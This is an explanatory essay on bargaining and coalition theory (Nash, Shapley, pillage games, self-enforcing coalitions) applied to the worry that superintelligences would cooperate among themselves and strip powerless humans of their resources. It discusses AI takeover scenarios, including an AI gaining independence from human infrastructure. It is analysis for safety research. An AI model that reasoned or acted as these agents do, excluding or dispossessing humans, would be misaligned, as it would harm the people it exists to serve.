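# Bargaining among superintelligent agents and what happens to powerless third parties

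## What is the problem of powerless third parties in bargaining?

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how agents with different aims reach agreements and what each agent gets. Agreements also affect people who took no part in making them. For example, two empires might agree on a border that runs through a village. If the villagers can neither withhold anything the empires need nor harm them, they are powerless third parties to the agreement.

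In writing on AI safety, the villagers are usually humanity and the empires are superintelligences, agents far more capable than any human at nearly every task, including strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this worry in June 2022 in item 34 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and says the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

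The item is a single sentence, and at least three claims sit inside it:

1. The superintelligences can reach an agreement with one another and keep it, although they want different things.
2. Humans cannot take part in that agreement.
3. Leaving humans out costs the superintelligences nothing, or at any rate less than they gain by it.

Item 34 gives a reason only for humans' inability to take part, which is that they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot check what it has bound itself to do. Item 35 discusses how the agents might agree by reasoning about each other's code. The claim that being left out harms humans stays implicit, though the argument seems to depend mostly on it. Being unable to negotiate is dangerous only when nobody who can negotiate has a reason to look after you. Adults set up trusts for newborns, for example, even though newborns cannot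 read a contract.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later filled the gap in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that two AIs settling who owns what have no need to assign most of the Earth's resources to humans who pose little threat and could put up little resistance.

### The standard model

Whether bargainers lose anything by excluding a party depends on what they could get with and without it. Bargaining theory has a precise vocabulary for this, much of which goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* by the mathematician John Nash (1950). Each bargainer in Nash's model has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and acts to maximise the expected value of that number, so an even chance of 10 or 0 counts as 5. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature,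 so the numbers can't be used to compare how much two bargainers want something.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill keeps his box, and Jack keeps his hat. Compared with making no deal, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. These amounts are their gains from agreement. The bargain is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available bargain would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

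Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines the disagreement point as the payoff to the players in the absence of any agreement. This is easy to identify for Bill and Jack, since each goes home with what he brought. Nash assumes that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so Bill cannot simply take the pen. *Gains from trade*, an essay on bargains between very unequal powers, makes the no-deal outcome equally clear by putting the two sides at opposite ends of a regulated wormhole through which only safe and simple goods can pass. Without some such barrier, the no-deal outcome may be much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about social contract theories, where the situation people return to if they fail to agree varies in hostility from theorist to theorist.

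The Nash bargaining solution picks, from the set $S$ of available agreements, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement point:

$$\max_{x \in S}\; (u_1(x) - d_1)\,(u_2(x) - d_2)$$

Here $u_1(x)$ and $u_2(x)$ are the two parties' utilities from agreement $x$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their disagreement payoffs, and neither accepts less than that payoff. Nash justified the product by proving that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the outcome is efficient, perfectly symmetrical bargainers gain equally, removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves the outcome unchanged, and so does rescaling either party's utility. Roth later showed that the same rule follows if one replaces efficiency with individual rationality, roughly the requirement that nobody signs a deal worse than no deal.

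### Two agents and 100 units of land

Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing 100 units of land, and each values land in proportion to its area. If talks fail, A can defend 20 units and B can defend 10. The other 70 become a contested zone that neither can use.

If A gets $x$ units, B gets $100 - x$, and the bargain maximises $(x - 20)(90 - x)$. The maximum is at $x = 55$, so A takes 55 units and B takes 45. Each gets 35 units more than its disagreement payoff, and the product of these gains is 1,225. An even split of the land would give gains of 30 and 40, with a product of only 1,200. The product is largest when A and B share equally the 70 units that agreement saves from the contested zone.

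A's advantage of 10 units comes entirely from its better position if the talks collapse. Leverage, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to impose a cost on it, works by changing what the parties would get in that case. If A could credibly threaten to drive B off its last 10 units, B's disagreement payoff would fall to zero and the split would move to 60 and 40. A would gain 5 units without carrying out the threat. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the earlier theory to cover bargaining with threats.

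There was, however, a third party living on 30 of the 100 units, inside the contested zone.

The calculation doesn't change, because the third party has no utility function or disagreement payoff in the formula, and its home is counted as part of the land to be divided. One could object that A and B should have bargained over 70 units. They would then have ended with 40 and 30, so sparing the third party would leave each with 15 fewer units. Whether this agreement is efficient depends on whose interests count. The example counts only those of A and B, which makes the agreement inefficient, because both can do better by taking the occupied land. If the third party is counted too, both agreements are efficient, since switching from either one to the other makes someone worse off.

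### Worse off than what?

The third party's no-interaction baseline, meaning what it would have had if the parties had never met, is 30 units. It has lost all of them, so it is natural to say that A and B have robbed it. But its disagreement point, meaning what it gets if it fails to reach a deal with them, is zero if A and B can settle with each other and then move in without its consent.

Philosophers who try to derive morality from rational agreement have disagreed about which of the two figures should count. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, refused to start the bargaining from the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, as the economist James Buchanan did, or from the point the parties would reach by threats, as John Harsanyi did. Gauthier's starting position rules out bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. According to Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*,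 worsening someone's situation means leaving them worse off than they could expect to be in one's absence, so merely failing to help does not count. By that test, A and B owe the third party no gifts, but they may not take its land. *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016), in the same tradition, defends the opposite answer, that it is rational to accept a division because one would do worse without an agreement. Its abstract describes the distinction as, often enough, "a matter of life and death".

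The disagreement point is the right baseline for predicting what A and B will do. Gauthier proposed the stricter starting position as a basis for markets and cooperation, and an agent might well honour it towards partners whose cooperation it wants, but the third party has no cooperation to withhold. The no-interaction baseline still measures how much the third party has lost, and it may show that A and B acted wrongly, but that gives them a reason to stop only if they already care about the third party's loss or about acting wrongly.

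### Absent, weak and powerless

Being left out of the negotiations and being powerless are easy to run together, and small changes to the land example pull them apart.

Suppose the third party never communicates with A or B but has planted mines on its 30 units of land, so that anyone else who enters ruins the ground. The land is now worthless to A and B, so they divide the remaining 70 units and leave the third party alone. It is safe even though it took no part in the talks.

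Now suppose there are no mines, but the third party could wreck 12 units before A and B evicted it. This makes it a weak party, with some leverage but much less than the others. If A and B bargain as a single bloc, they can have 88 units without its consent or share 100 with it. The Nash solution divides the 12 units at stake equally, so the third party gets 6.

| Position of the third party | A gets | B gets | Third party gets |
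|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, with its land mined | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Present, able to wreck 12 units | 52 | 42 | 6 |
| Powerless | 55 | 45 | 0 |

The weak party's 6 units depend on the damage it can do, not on the 30 units it used to hold. It could lose even these 6, because A and B have to believe it would carry out a threat from which it gains nothing, and they will disarm it beforehand if that takes less than 6 units' worth of effort.

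*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an essay about plans to keep AIs in check by playing them off against each other, illustrates weakness more fully. In its example, two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. They hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe, which knows where the resources are, offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. That nation takes the offer seriously, but the two nations talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. The rival learns of the scheme and makes a better counter-offer, and the nations divide the territory between them. A powerless party has less than this tribe, which had something to offer and got a hearing.

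It matters whether humans would be weak parties or powerless ones. In a draft on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several would be safer, partly because humanity may still wield influence within a coalition, as smaller states do in international relations. But small states, though weak, have votes, ports, soldiers and the option of changing sides. The argument has some force only if humans also keep some leverage.

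Humans have leverage today because they run the power stations and chip factories on which every AI system depends. Yudkowsky expects this to end quickly. *AGI Ruin* claims in item 2 that a sufficiently capable system could make itself independent of human infrastructure, for instance by ordering custom proteins over the internet and having an unwitting person mix them into the first stage of a nanoscale factory. One can doubt this particular route and still accept that there will be others. "Powerless" describes humans after some such transition, which the argument about the twenty superintelligences assumes has already happened.

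### An argument about incentives

Nash proved that the product rule follows from his conditions. Item 34 is a forecast about which conditions will hold, and there is no proof of it to inspect. An equilibrium is a situation in which no agent gains by changing its own conduct alone. The same agents can have several equilibria, so calling an outcome an equilibrium is not enough to show that it will occur. If all twenty superintelligences stood ready to punish any of their number that seized human land, leaving the land alone could be an equilibrium too. Yudkowsky selects one equilibrium with the adjectives "natural" and "obvious", and the case for that choice has to come from what the agents stand to gain.

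The problem depends mostly on a few questions, one of which is whether there will be more than one superintelligence. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) treats a fairly stable world of many competing and cooperating AIs as a real possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is hard to predict, and that a single dominant system is at least as worth planning for.

The AIs might also fail to agree, which would not necessarily protect the third party. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from mid-2026, describes two AIs that can make credible commitments before they negotiate. They may still end up without a deal if, for example, one locks in a demand for 50% of a resource while the other locks in 70%. Each then falls back on whatever it had planned to do if bargaining failed, possibly a fight. In the land example, a breakdown leaves the third party living in the contested zone,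 unharmed if A and B stay out of it but killed if they shell it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also raise the danger that humanity becomes a civilian casualty of a long war between AIs.

A balance of power among the AIs does not by itself protect outsiders either. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out, in reply to hopes for something like the American constitution's checks and balances, that AIs might deal with one another by voluntary agreement and still act towards humans as an unchecked government. AI A can stop AI B from taking A's land, but A has no evident motive to stop B from taking anyone else's, particularly when A gets half.

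The remaining question is whether humans would still have anything the superintelligences need or fear and, if not, whether any of the agents has another reason to leave them alone. That reason might not have to be strong. If the territory in the example grew from 100 units to a million, with the same disagreement payoffs, A and B would each end up with about half a million. To spare the third party, each would still have to give up 15 units, now about 0.003% of its share. A very faint concern for the third party, or a very small risk of punishment, would be enough to outweigh that loss. But an agent that maximises land and has no such reason will take the 15 units, however many it already has.

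## How do bargaining models treat someone who has no say?

The third party in the land example lost its home partly because the formula did not include it. Game theorists have built many models that use other rules or have room for more players. Some of these assign a good share to parties who contribute very little, but only where the modeller has assumed that those parties can refuse or retaliate, or has written a share for them into the rules.

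### Two bargainers and an outsider

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that a bargaining rule picks an agreement based only on the bargainers' payoffs with and without a deal. Two negotiations with the same payoffs therefore have the same solution, even if they are physically very different. Critics have objected to this feature, known as welfarism, but every rule in Kıbrıs's survey has it.

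So if the third party in the land example is a village that cannot resist, and neither A nor B cares about the villagers, their interests won't affect the outcome under any such rule. Switching from one such rule to another may change how A and B divide the land, but it won't save the village.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes the best-known alternative to Nash's rule. It drops Nash's condition that removing unchosen options leaves the outcome unchanged. It instead requires, roughly, that a bargainer should not lose when new agreements become available, provided the most the other side could hope for stays the same. Under the resulting rule, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the land example, A could hope for at most 90 units, since B can defend 10, and B could hope for at most 80, since A can defend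 20. Each could therefore gain at most 70 over what it can defend. Each gets half of that gain, so the split is 55 and 45, as before.

The two rules give different results when the bargainers differ in their attitude to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on EU goods. The candidate is more risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff. Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/3, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets it at about 0.38. Neither calculation includes an exporter in another country who loses customers to EU firms as the tariff falls. That loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal. All the conditions behind both rules concern the bargainers' own payoffs, so neither rule takes externalities into account.

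One could also model the haggling itself. In the alternating-offers game of the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982), A proposes a division, B accepts or refuses, and after a refusal B makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies the value of what remains by a discount factor $\delta$, a little below 1. The proposer offers just enough to stop the other side from waiting for its own turn. If the proposer's share is $x$, the responder could get $x$ one round later, which is worth $\delta x$ now, so

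$$1 - x = \delta x, \qquad x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ the first proposer gets 52.6% of the total, and with $\delta = 0.99$ it gets 50.3%. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as both sides become more patient. B gets nearly half because it can reject an offer and make its own. The villagers have no turn in the game, so their patience doesn't affect the outcome.

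Nor does it help to bring in threats. In the two-stage game that Nash used to model them in 1953, each player first chooses what it will do if talks fail, and then demands a payoff. If the demands are incompatible, the threats determine what the players get. When A and B are dividing 100 units of land, and their threats would leave them with $d_A$ and $d_B$, A ends up with

$$\frac{100 + d_A - d_B}{2}.$$

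Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters, so a threat can help the side that makes it even if carrying it out would hurt that side. If A would lose 4 units by driving B off its last 10, threatening to do so would change the disagreement payoffs to 16 and 0 and still raise A's share from 55 to 58. This assumes that A would carry out the threat. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's one-off game.

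By contrast, a threat to burn the village changes neither $d_A$ nor $d_B$ if B doesn't care about the villagers, so A gains nothing by using them as hostages.

### Giving the third party a seat

The obvious fix is to count the third party, C, as a player. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines a coalitional game as a list of players and a characteristic function $v$. For any group of players $S$, called a coalition, $v(S)$ is the total payoff its members can achieve by working together, which they can divide however they like.

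Suppose A and B can make 100 together and nothing separately, and C adds nothing to any coalition it joins. Then $v(AB)$ and $v(ABC)$ are both 100, and every other coalition is worth zero. Game theorists call a participant like C a null player.

A division of the 100 belongs to the core if no coalition could get more by leaving. A and B could get 100 by leaving together, so any division in the core must give them the full 100, which leaves nothing for C. The core doesn't determine how A and B split it, since both 50–50 and 90–10 belong to the core.

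The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives a single answer. Imagine that the players enter a room in random order, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the value of the group already there. A player's Shapley value is its average receipt over all the possible orders:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S) - v(S \setminus i)\bigr)$$

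Here $n$ is the number of players, $s$ is the size of coalition $S$, and the fraction is the chance that player $i$'s arrival completes $S$. A adds 100 when B arrives before A, which happens in three of the six possible orders, so A gets 50. B also gets 50, and C gets nothing.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The modern list, restated in *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026), has four: the players share the whole of $v(ABC)$, interchangeable players get equal amounts, payoffs add up when two games are combined, and a null player gets zero. Shapley's original list had three. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the original efficiency condition already implied that if some group accounts for all the value in a game, its members share all of it.

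Shapley's theorem assumes that a null player, one who adds nothing to any coalition, gets zero, so a reader who finds C's zero unfair can reject that assumption. The same result in the core is harder to reject, because the core's definition includes no condition about null players. C gets nothing because A and B can leave any deal that gives C a share and keep the full amount for themselves.

### A contribution or a veto

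Now suppose C is slightly useful, so that all three together make 106. C adds 6 if it arrives last, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, and A and B get 52 each. In the core, C can get anything from 0 to 6. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) selects the core allocation with the largest product of payoffs, which here gives A and B 50 each and C 6. This rule is the most favorable of the three to C, but it still gives C no more than it adds.

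Suppose instead that C still contributes nothing, but no deal is valid without its signature. The three-player version of Nash's rule maximises $x_A\,x_B\,x_C$, where the shares add up to 100, so each player gets a third. The Shapley value also gives each player a third, because A and B can now achieve nothing without C, which reduces $v(AB)$ from 100 to zero. C was present in both cases, so its protection here comes from the veto.

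The many-player Nash rule assumes that an agreement needs everyone's consent and that any single player can bring about the disagreement outcome by refusing, as Kıbrıs states explicitly. Applying the rule to humans and superintelligences therefore gives the humans a veto, so one should be careful about using it to work out the humans' share.

A party can have a vote but no veto, and its vote may never affect the outcome. In the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve of the seventeen votes. The other countries all had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never total eleven, and Luxembourg's single vote could never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Luxembourg was therefore a null player on those proposals,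 though it could block anything that required unanimity.

Being useful isn't enough either if someone else is equally useful. Suppose A can make 100 with B or with C, and needs only one of them. The Shapley value gives B and C 16.7 each. In the core, A gets the full 100, because B and C would undercut each other. If B asks for 10, A can turn to C, who would rather have 5 than nothing, and B can then ask for less than C. Bachrach and colleagues state the general result for games in which a coalition wins either everything or nothing. If any players have a veto, they get all the gains in the core. A human who offers to help a superintelligence might be in B's position, because billions of others could offer much the same thing.

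### Who decides what C is worth

The numbers in $v$ depend on whether property rights bind. Suppose the 100 are units of land, which A and B can hold only with each other's agreement, and C lives on 30 of them. If property rights bind, $v(C)$ is 30 and $v(AB)$ is 70. C then gets exactly 30 both in the core and under the Shapley value, which gives A and B 35 each. If A and B can take the land, $v(C)$ is 0 and $v(AB)$ is 100, and the Shapley value gives A and B 50 each and C nothing.

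| What the model assumes | $v(C)$ | $v(AB)$ | Shapley value for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's property is safe | 30 | 70 | 35, 35, 30 |
| A and B can take it | 0 | 100 | 50, 50, 0 |

The modeller determined what happens to C before any bargaining began, by choosing what to write in the second column. Citing the first row as evidence that bargaining protects property would therefore be circular. Whether A and B would stay allies after seizing the land is a separate question.

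John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field, set $v(S)$ at what coalition $S$ could secure for itself if all the other players combined to keep its payoff as low as possible. By that standard, a powerless party has a value of zero whatever it owns. This includes the third party from the last section that mined its own land, because A and B could still ruin the land out of spite. That seems too pessimistic, since they would have no reason to do so.

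*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) studies a different measure, developed by Nash, Shapley and John Harsanyi, which accounts for the players' ability to threaten one another. So a party that can do damage may have a valuable position even if it produces nothing, like the weak party that could wreck 12 units.

### When an outsider's fate depends on how the others group

C's worth may also depend on what the others do, which no single value of $v(C)$ can express. In the original land example, the third party keeps its 30 units as long as A and B disagree and loses them once they settle.

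In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed a more general kind of game, in which a partition function gives each coalition's worth for every way the remaining players might group themselves. If a vertical bar separates the groups, C's position is

$$V(C;\; A \mid B \mid C) = 30, \qquad V(C;\; AB \mid C) = 0.$$

*The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) defines a game as having externalities if the value of some coalition depends on how the players outside it group themselves. The externality is negative when a merger among those outsiders makes the coalition worse off, as here, and positive when it makes the coalition better off.

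*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) gives an example of each kind. In one, three countries pay to control pollution, and each benefits equally from the total amount of control. If the countries are identical, their technology parameter is 1, and all act separately, each has a payoff of 2.67. If two of them cooperate, they control more pollution, and the third benefits without paying for it. Its payoff rises to about 3.50, slightly more than the 3.46 it would get as an equal member of an agreement among all three. A country therefore does best when it is left out, and the paper shows that the full agreement falls apart for that reason.

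The other example is a race between three firms to win a prize worth 1. Firms that team up become more productive. When this synergy is strong enough, two partners can together expect more than two thirds of the prize, and their payoff approaches the whole prize as the synergy grows without limit. The third firm is as capable as before but faces a much stronger opponent.

A deal among superintelligences could help or harm humans, who would have no say in it. Humans would benefit if the deal ended a war that was poisoning the atmosphere. If it divided up the Earth's surface, humans would be in the position of the third firm or a worse one, since the firm keeps its factory and humans might not keep their land.

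C's expected payoff then depends on how likely A and B are to reach an agreement. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) lets a coalition assign a probability to each way the outsiders might group, from all staying separate to all uniting. If C thinks A and B have an 80% chance of uniting, its land has an expected value of 6 units to C. Anything that makes A and B better at reaching agreements, such as a more reliable way to make commitments, lowers that figure.

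Several theorists have extended the Shapley value to these games, but they disagree about what worth to assign a coalition standing alone. *Steady Marginality* (2011) describes two extremes among the proposals. An "externality-free" value uses the coalition's worth when the outsiders have not merged, which would credit C with its 30 units. The economist Ben McQuillin's value uses its worth when they have all merged, which would credit C with nothing. Under either value, A and B can have all 100 units by uniting, so any credit C receives has to come out of what they could take.

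### Building in a floor

Some theorists have deliberately dropped the null-player condition. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues list the moral objections to it, which are that it bases claims only on productive contribution, gives no weight to need or vulnerability, and would justify excluding unemployed people from social security.

A simple remedy is to mix the Shapley value with equal division. The egalitarian Shapley values, which Joosten introduced in 1996, put a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on equal division and the rest on the Shapley value:

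$$\varphi^{\alpha} = \alpha\,\varphi^{\text{equal}} + (1-\alpha)\,\varphi^{\text{Shapley}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a C that adds nothing gets 3.3 of the 100. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues replace the null-player condition with a weaker one of their own and keep Shapley's other three. The rules that meet these conditions all follow this formula, but $\alpha$ can be any number, including a negative one. At $\alpha = -0.1$, C has to pay the others 3.3. Relaxing the condition that gives C nothing therefore doesn't guarantee C a positive share unless one also requires $\alpha$ to be positive.

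The solidarity value of Nowak and Radzik (1994) gives C more. Each arriving player receives the average contribution of all members of the new group, including itself, instead of its own contribution. The full group of three would lose 100 if A left, 100 if B left and nothing if C left, so the average contribution is 66.7. C receives this amount when it arrives last, which happens in a third of the orders. In the other orders it receives nothing, because the smaller groups it completes are worth nothing. Its average across all orders is therefore 22.2.

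Vohra and Ray arrive at a floor by another route, in a model where players can walk out. Their players aim for as much equality as they can have without provoking a walkout, and any group that walks out must follow the same principle and divide its takings equally. In one of their examples, rescaled so that all three players can make 100 together, players 1 and 2 can make 80 without player 3. Compte and Jehiel's rule gives 40, 40 and 20, while Vohra and Ray get 40, 30 and 30, with either player 1 or player 2 receiving the 40.

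In the case where C adds nothing, this gives 50 to A and 25 each to B and C. B would gain by leaving with A, but the two would have to take 50 each, so A, who already has 50, would gain nothing. If B could offer A 51 and keep 49, both would leave and C would get nothing, so C's share depends on B being unable to make that offer.

| Rule, when C adds nothing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 0 |
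| Egalitarian Shapley value, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 48.3 | 48.3 | 3.3 |
| Solidarity value | 38.9 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| Vohra and Ray | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

In every row except the top one, A and B together get less than the 100 they could have without C. If they are self-interested and free to make any deal, they have no reason to adopt such a rule. Kıbrıs points out that one can read a bargaining rule as a description of what bargainers will do or as advice to an arbitrator. Nash meant his as a description. The floors make more sense as advice, which may well be good, but it only works if A and B have to obey the arbitrator or already want to follow the advice. People in experiments often give money to strangers who can't refuse it or retaliate. This suggests that many humans want something of the kind, but an agent with a different utility function might not.

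Self-interested players might also support a floor as insurance if they don't yet know which of them will be C. They might all agree in advance that C should get something. But A and B already know who they are, they never made such an agreement, and C has no way to enforce one. Unemployed people receive benefits partly because a government can tax people who have jobs, and in this game nobody can tax A and B.

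## When do strong parties divide up what a weaker party holds?

In the last section, C's share often depended on whether the modeller had written C's property rights into the game. Some theorists have built models without property rights, in which any group can take what a weaker group holds. Even in these models, the strongest player often doesn't end up with everything, because the players who could help it rob a weak neighbour, or stand aside while it does so, can see that they would be robbed next. This protects some weak players, but not a player whose removal would leave everyone else as safe as before.

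### Pillage games

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced the pillage game, in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one "costlessly and with certainty". The players hold shares of a fixed amount of wealth. A power function determines each coalition's power from who belongs to it and what they own. Adding a member never makes a coalition weaker, and making every member richer always makes it stronger.

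Any change from one division of the wealth, $x$, to another has winners, $W$, and losers, $L$. The new division dominates the old one if the winners are more powerful than the losers before the change:

$$\pi(W, x) > \pi(L, x)$$

Players who neither gain nor lose stay out of it.

In the simplest model, a coalition's power is its members' total wealth. Suppose three players own a third each. Players 1 and 2 together hold two thirds, so they can rob player 3 and end up with half each. Neither can then rob the other, because they are equally strong and player 3 has no wealth left to add to either side.

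No other division dominates this one, so it is in the core. Jordan (2003) had already found, in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, that the only other divisions in the core are those in which one player owns everything. But the core may be too strict a test of which divisions will last, because it rules out a division if anyone could profit from a robbery, even if that robbery would set off another.

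Jordan therefore uses the stable set, an older idea of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A set of divisions is stable if no division in the set dominates another one in it, and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside. For three players whose wealth is their power, Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, give the stable set as:

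- one player owns everything;
- two players own half each;
- one player owns half and the other two own a quarter each.

Counting the different ways to assign the shares, that makes nine divisions.

Players 2 and 3, with a quarter each, can protect their holdings from player 1, who has a half, by defending each other. Player 1 is twice as strong as player 2 and could take its quarter if player 3 did not intervene. Player 3 would lose nothing in that attack, but player 1 would then hold three quarters and could take player 3's quarter as well. Player 3 can foresee this, so it has reason to help defend player 2. Together they hold a half, which is just enough to stop player 1. Jordan proved that stable sets in general can be interpreted this way, as the divisions that nobody can profitably upset, given consistent expectations about what would happen next. The economist Robin Hanson has made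 a similar argument informally about AIs and the law.

A division of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three players is unstable, because player 2 can rob player 3 and end up with half. Player 1 has no reason to step in, because it loses nothing and the two would then be equally strong, so player 2 couldn't rob it next. Saxton (2011) proved in *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* that a stable set for three players contains at most 27 divisions, whatever the power function. Polborn and Polborn (2025) report in *Power Consolidation* that a related model by Niou and Ordeshook (1990) is stable only when one agent controls exactly half of the resources.

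Other power functions give other results. If the larger group always wins and wealth only breaks ties, the stable set contains only divisions in which two players have half the wealth each and the third has nothing. For one function that combines group size and wealth, Jordan found no stable set, so the model makes no prediction.

Suppose A and B hold 35 units of land each and C holds 30, but C has almost no power because a unit of land gives it only a hundredth of the power it gives A or B. If A took all 30 units, it would have 65 against B's 35 and would take B's land next, so B has good reason to resist. But if A and B take 15 units each, they end up with 50 each and neither can rob the other. The fear of being next affects how A and B divide C's land, but they still take all of it.

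### Expelling partners one at a time

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2006; final version 2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin present a second model, of who stays in power when partners can turn on each other. They had dictatorships and juntas in mind. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members'. Under majority rule, a coalition can expel everyone else if it has more than half of the total power of those still in the game. Expelled players get nothing and can't come back. The players who remain at the end share the resources according to a fixed rule, for example in proportion to their power.

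The players can't make binding promises, either about shares or about leaving one another alone. A player invited to join an expulsion therefore has to ask whether it would survive the next one. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that is both able to expel the rest and self-enforcing itself. The definition refers to itself, but one can apply it by starting with the smallest coalitions:

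1. A single player is self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to expel.
2. Two players with unequal powers are not, because the stronger one can expel the other.
3. Three players with unequal powers are self-enforcing unless one of them is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be expelled in turn, so it refuses.
4. For a larger group $X$, list all the smaller coalitions that are self-enforcing and have more than half of its power. If there are none, everyone stays. Otherwise, the one with the least total power takes over.

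With $M(X)$ for that list and $\gamma_A$ for the power of coalition $A$, the ruling coalition is

$$\phi(X) = \arg\min_{A \in M(X) \cup \{X\}} \gamma_A.$$

The least powerful coalition wins because each of its members has a larger share of the coalition's power, and so of the resources, than they would in any other coalition on the list. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The ruling coalition must be drawn from the existing players, be able to win, and be self-enforcing, and its members must not pass up a better coalition that meets the same tests. They also show that the rule picks a single coalition unless two are exactly equal in power, and that rational players reach the same outcome in a game of proposals and votes.

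If three players have powers 3, 4 and 5, none has more than half of the total of 12. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one therefore has no reason to join, and all three players stay, with 25%, 33% and 42% of the resources.

The table shows which groups of three would hold together if a weak fourth player joined, for a newcomer with a power of 0.1 and for one with a power of 2.2.

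| Group of three | Newcomer has 0.1 | Newcomer has 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Holds, total 12 | Holds, total 12 |
| Newcomer, 4, 5 | 5 outweighs 4.1 | Holds, total 11.2 |
| Newcomer, 3, 5 | 5 outweighs 3.1 | Holds, total 10.2 |
| Newcomer, 3, 4 | 4 outweighs 3.1 | Holds, total 9.2 |

If the newcomer has a power of 0.1, the original three expel it. They are the only stable group, and they can expel the newcomer without disturbing the balance among themselves.

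If a newcomer with a power of 2.2 joins players 3, 4 and 5, whose powers match their numbers, each of the four possible groups of three holds together and has a majority. The least powerful of these groups is the newcomer, player 3 and player 4, and they expel player 5, the strongest player. Player 4's share rises from 33% to 43%, player 3's rises from 25% to 33%, and the newcomer gets 24%. Players 3 and 4 couldn't do this before the newcomer joined, because player 3 would have been left alone with player 4, who could then have expelled it. Player 3 now needs the newcomer as an ally against player 4, so the newcomer is safe too.

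One can work out the result for any level of power the newcomer might have, ignoring exact ties:

| Newcomer's power | Who rules | Who goes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 3, 4, 5 | The newcomer |
| 1 to 5 | 3, 4, the newcomer | 5 |
| 5 to 12 | 3, 4, 5 | The newcomer |
| Above 12 | The newcomer | 3, 4, 5 |

So the newcomer would be better off with a power of 2 than with a power of 10, because a weak partner is no danger to the others and leaves them larger shares. But it needs a power of at least 1, the gap in power between players 3 and 4. Below that, it can't protect 3 from 4, so 3 has no reason to protect it.

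Acemoglu and colleagues prove in general that adding players whose combined power is small enough never changes the ruling coalition. Splitting a negligible amount of power among billions of people wouldn't help them, because only the total matters. Suppose the twenty superintelligences in item 34 of *AGI Ruin* had nearly equal powers, so that any larger group of them outweighed any smaller one. Only groups of 1, 3, 7 or 15 would then be self-enforcing, and only 15 is a majority of twenty. The fifteen weakest would expel the five strongest, along with any humans with negligible power.

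### How long the protection lasts

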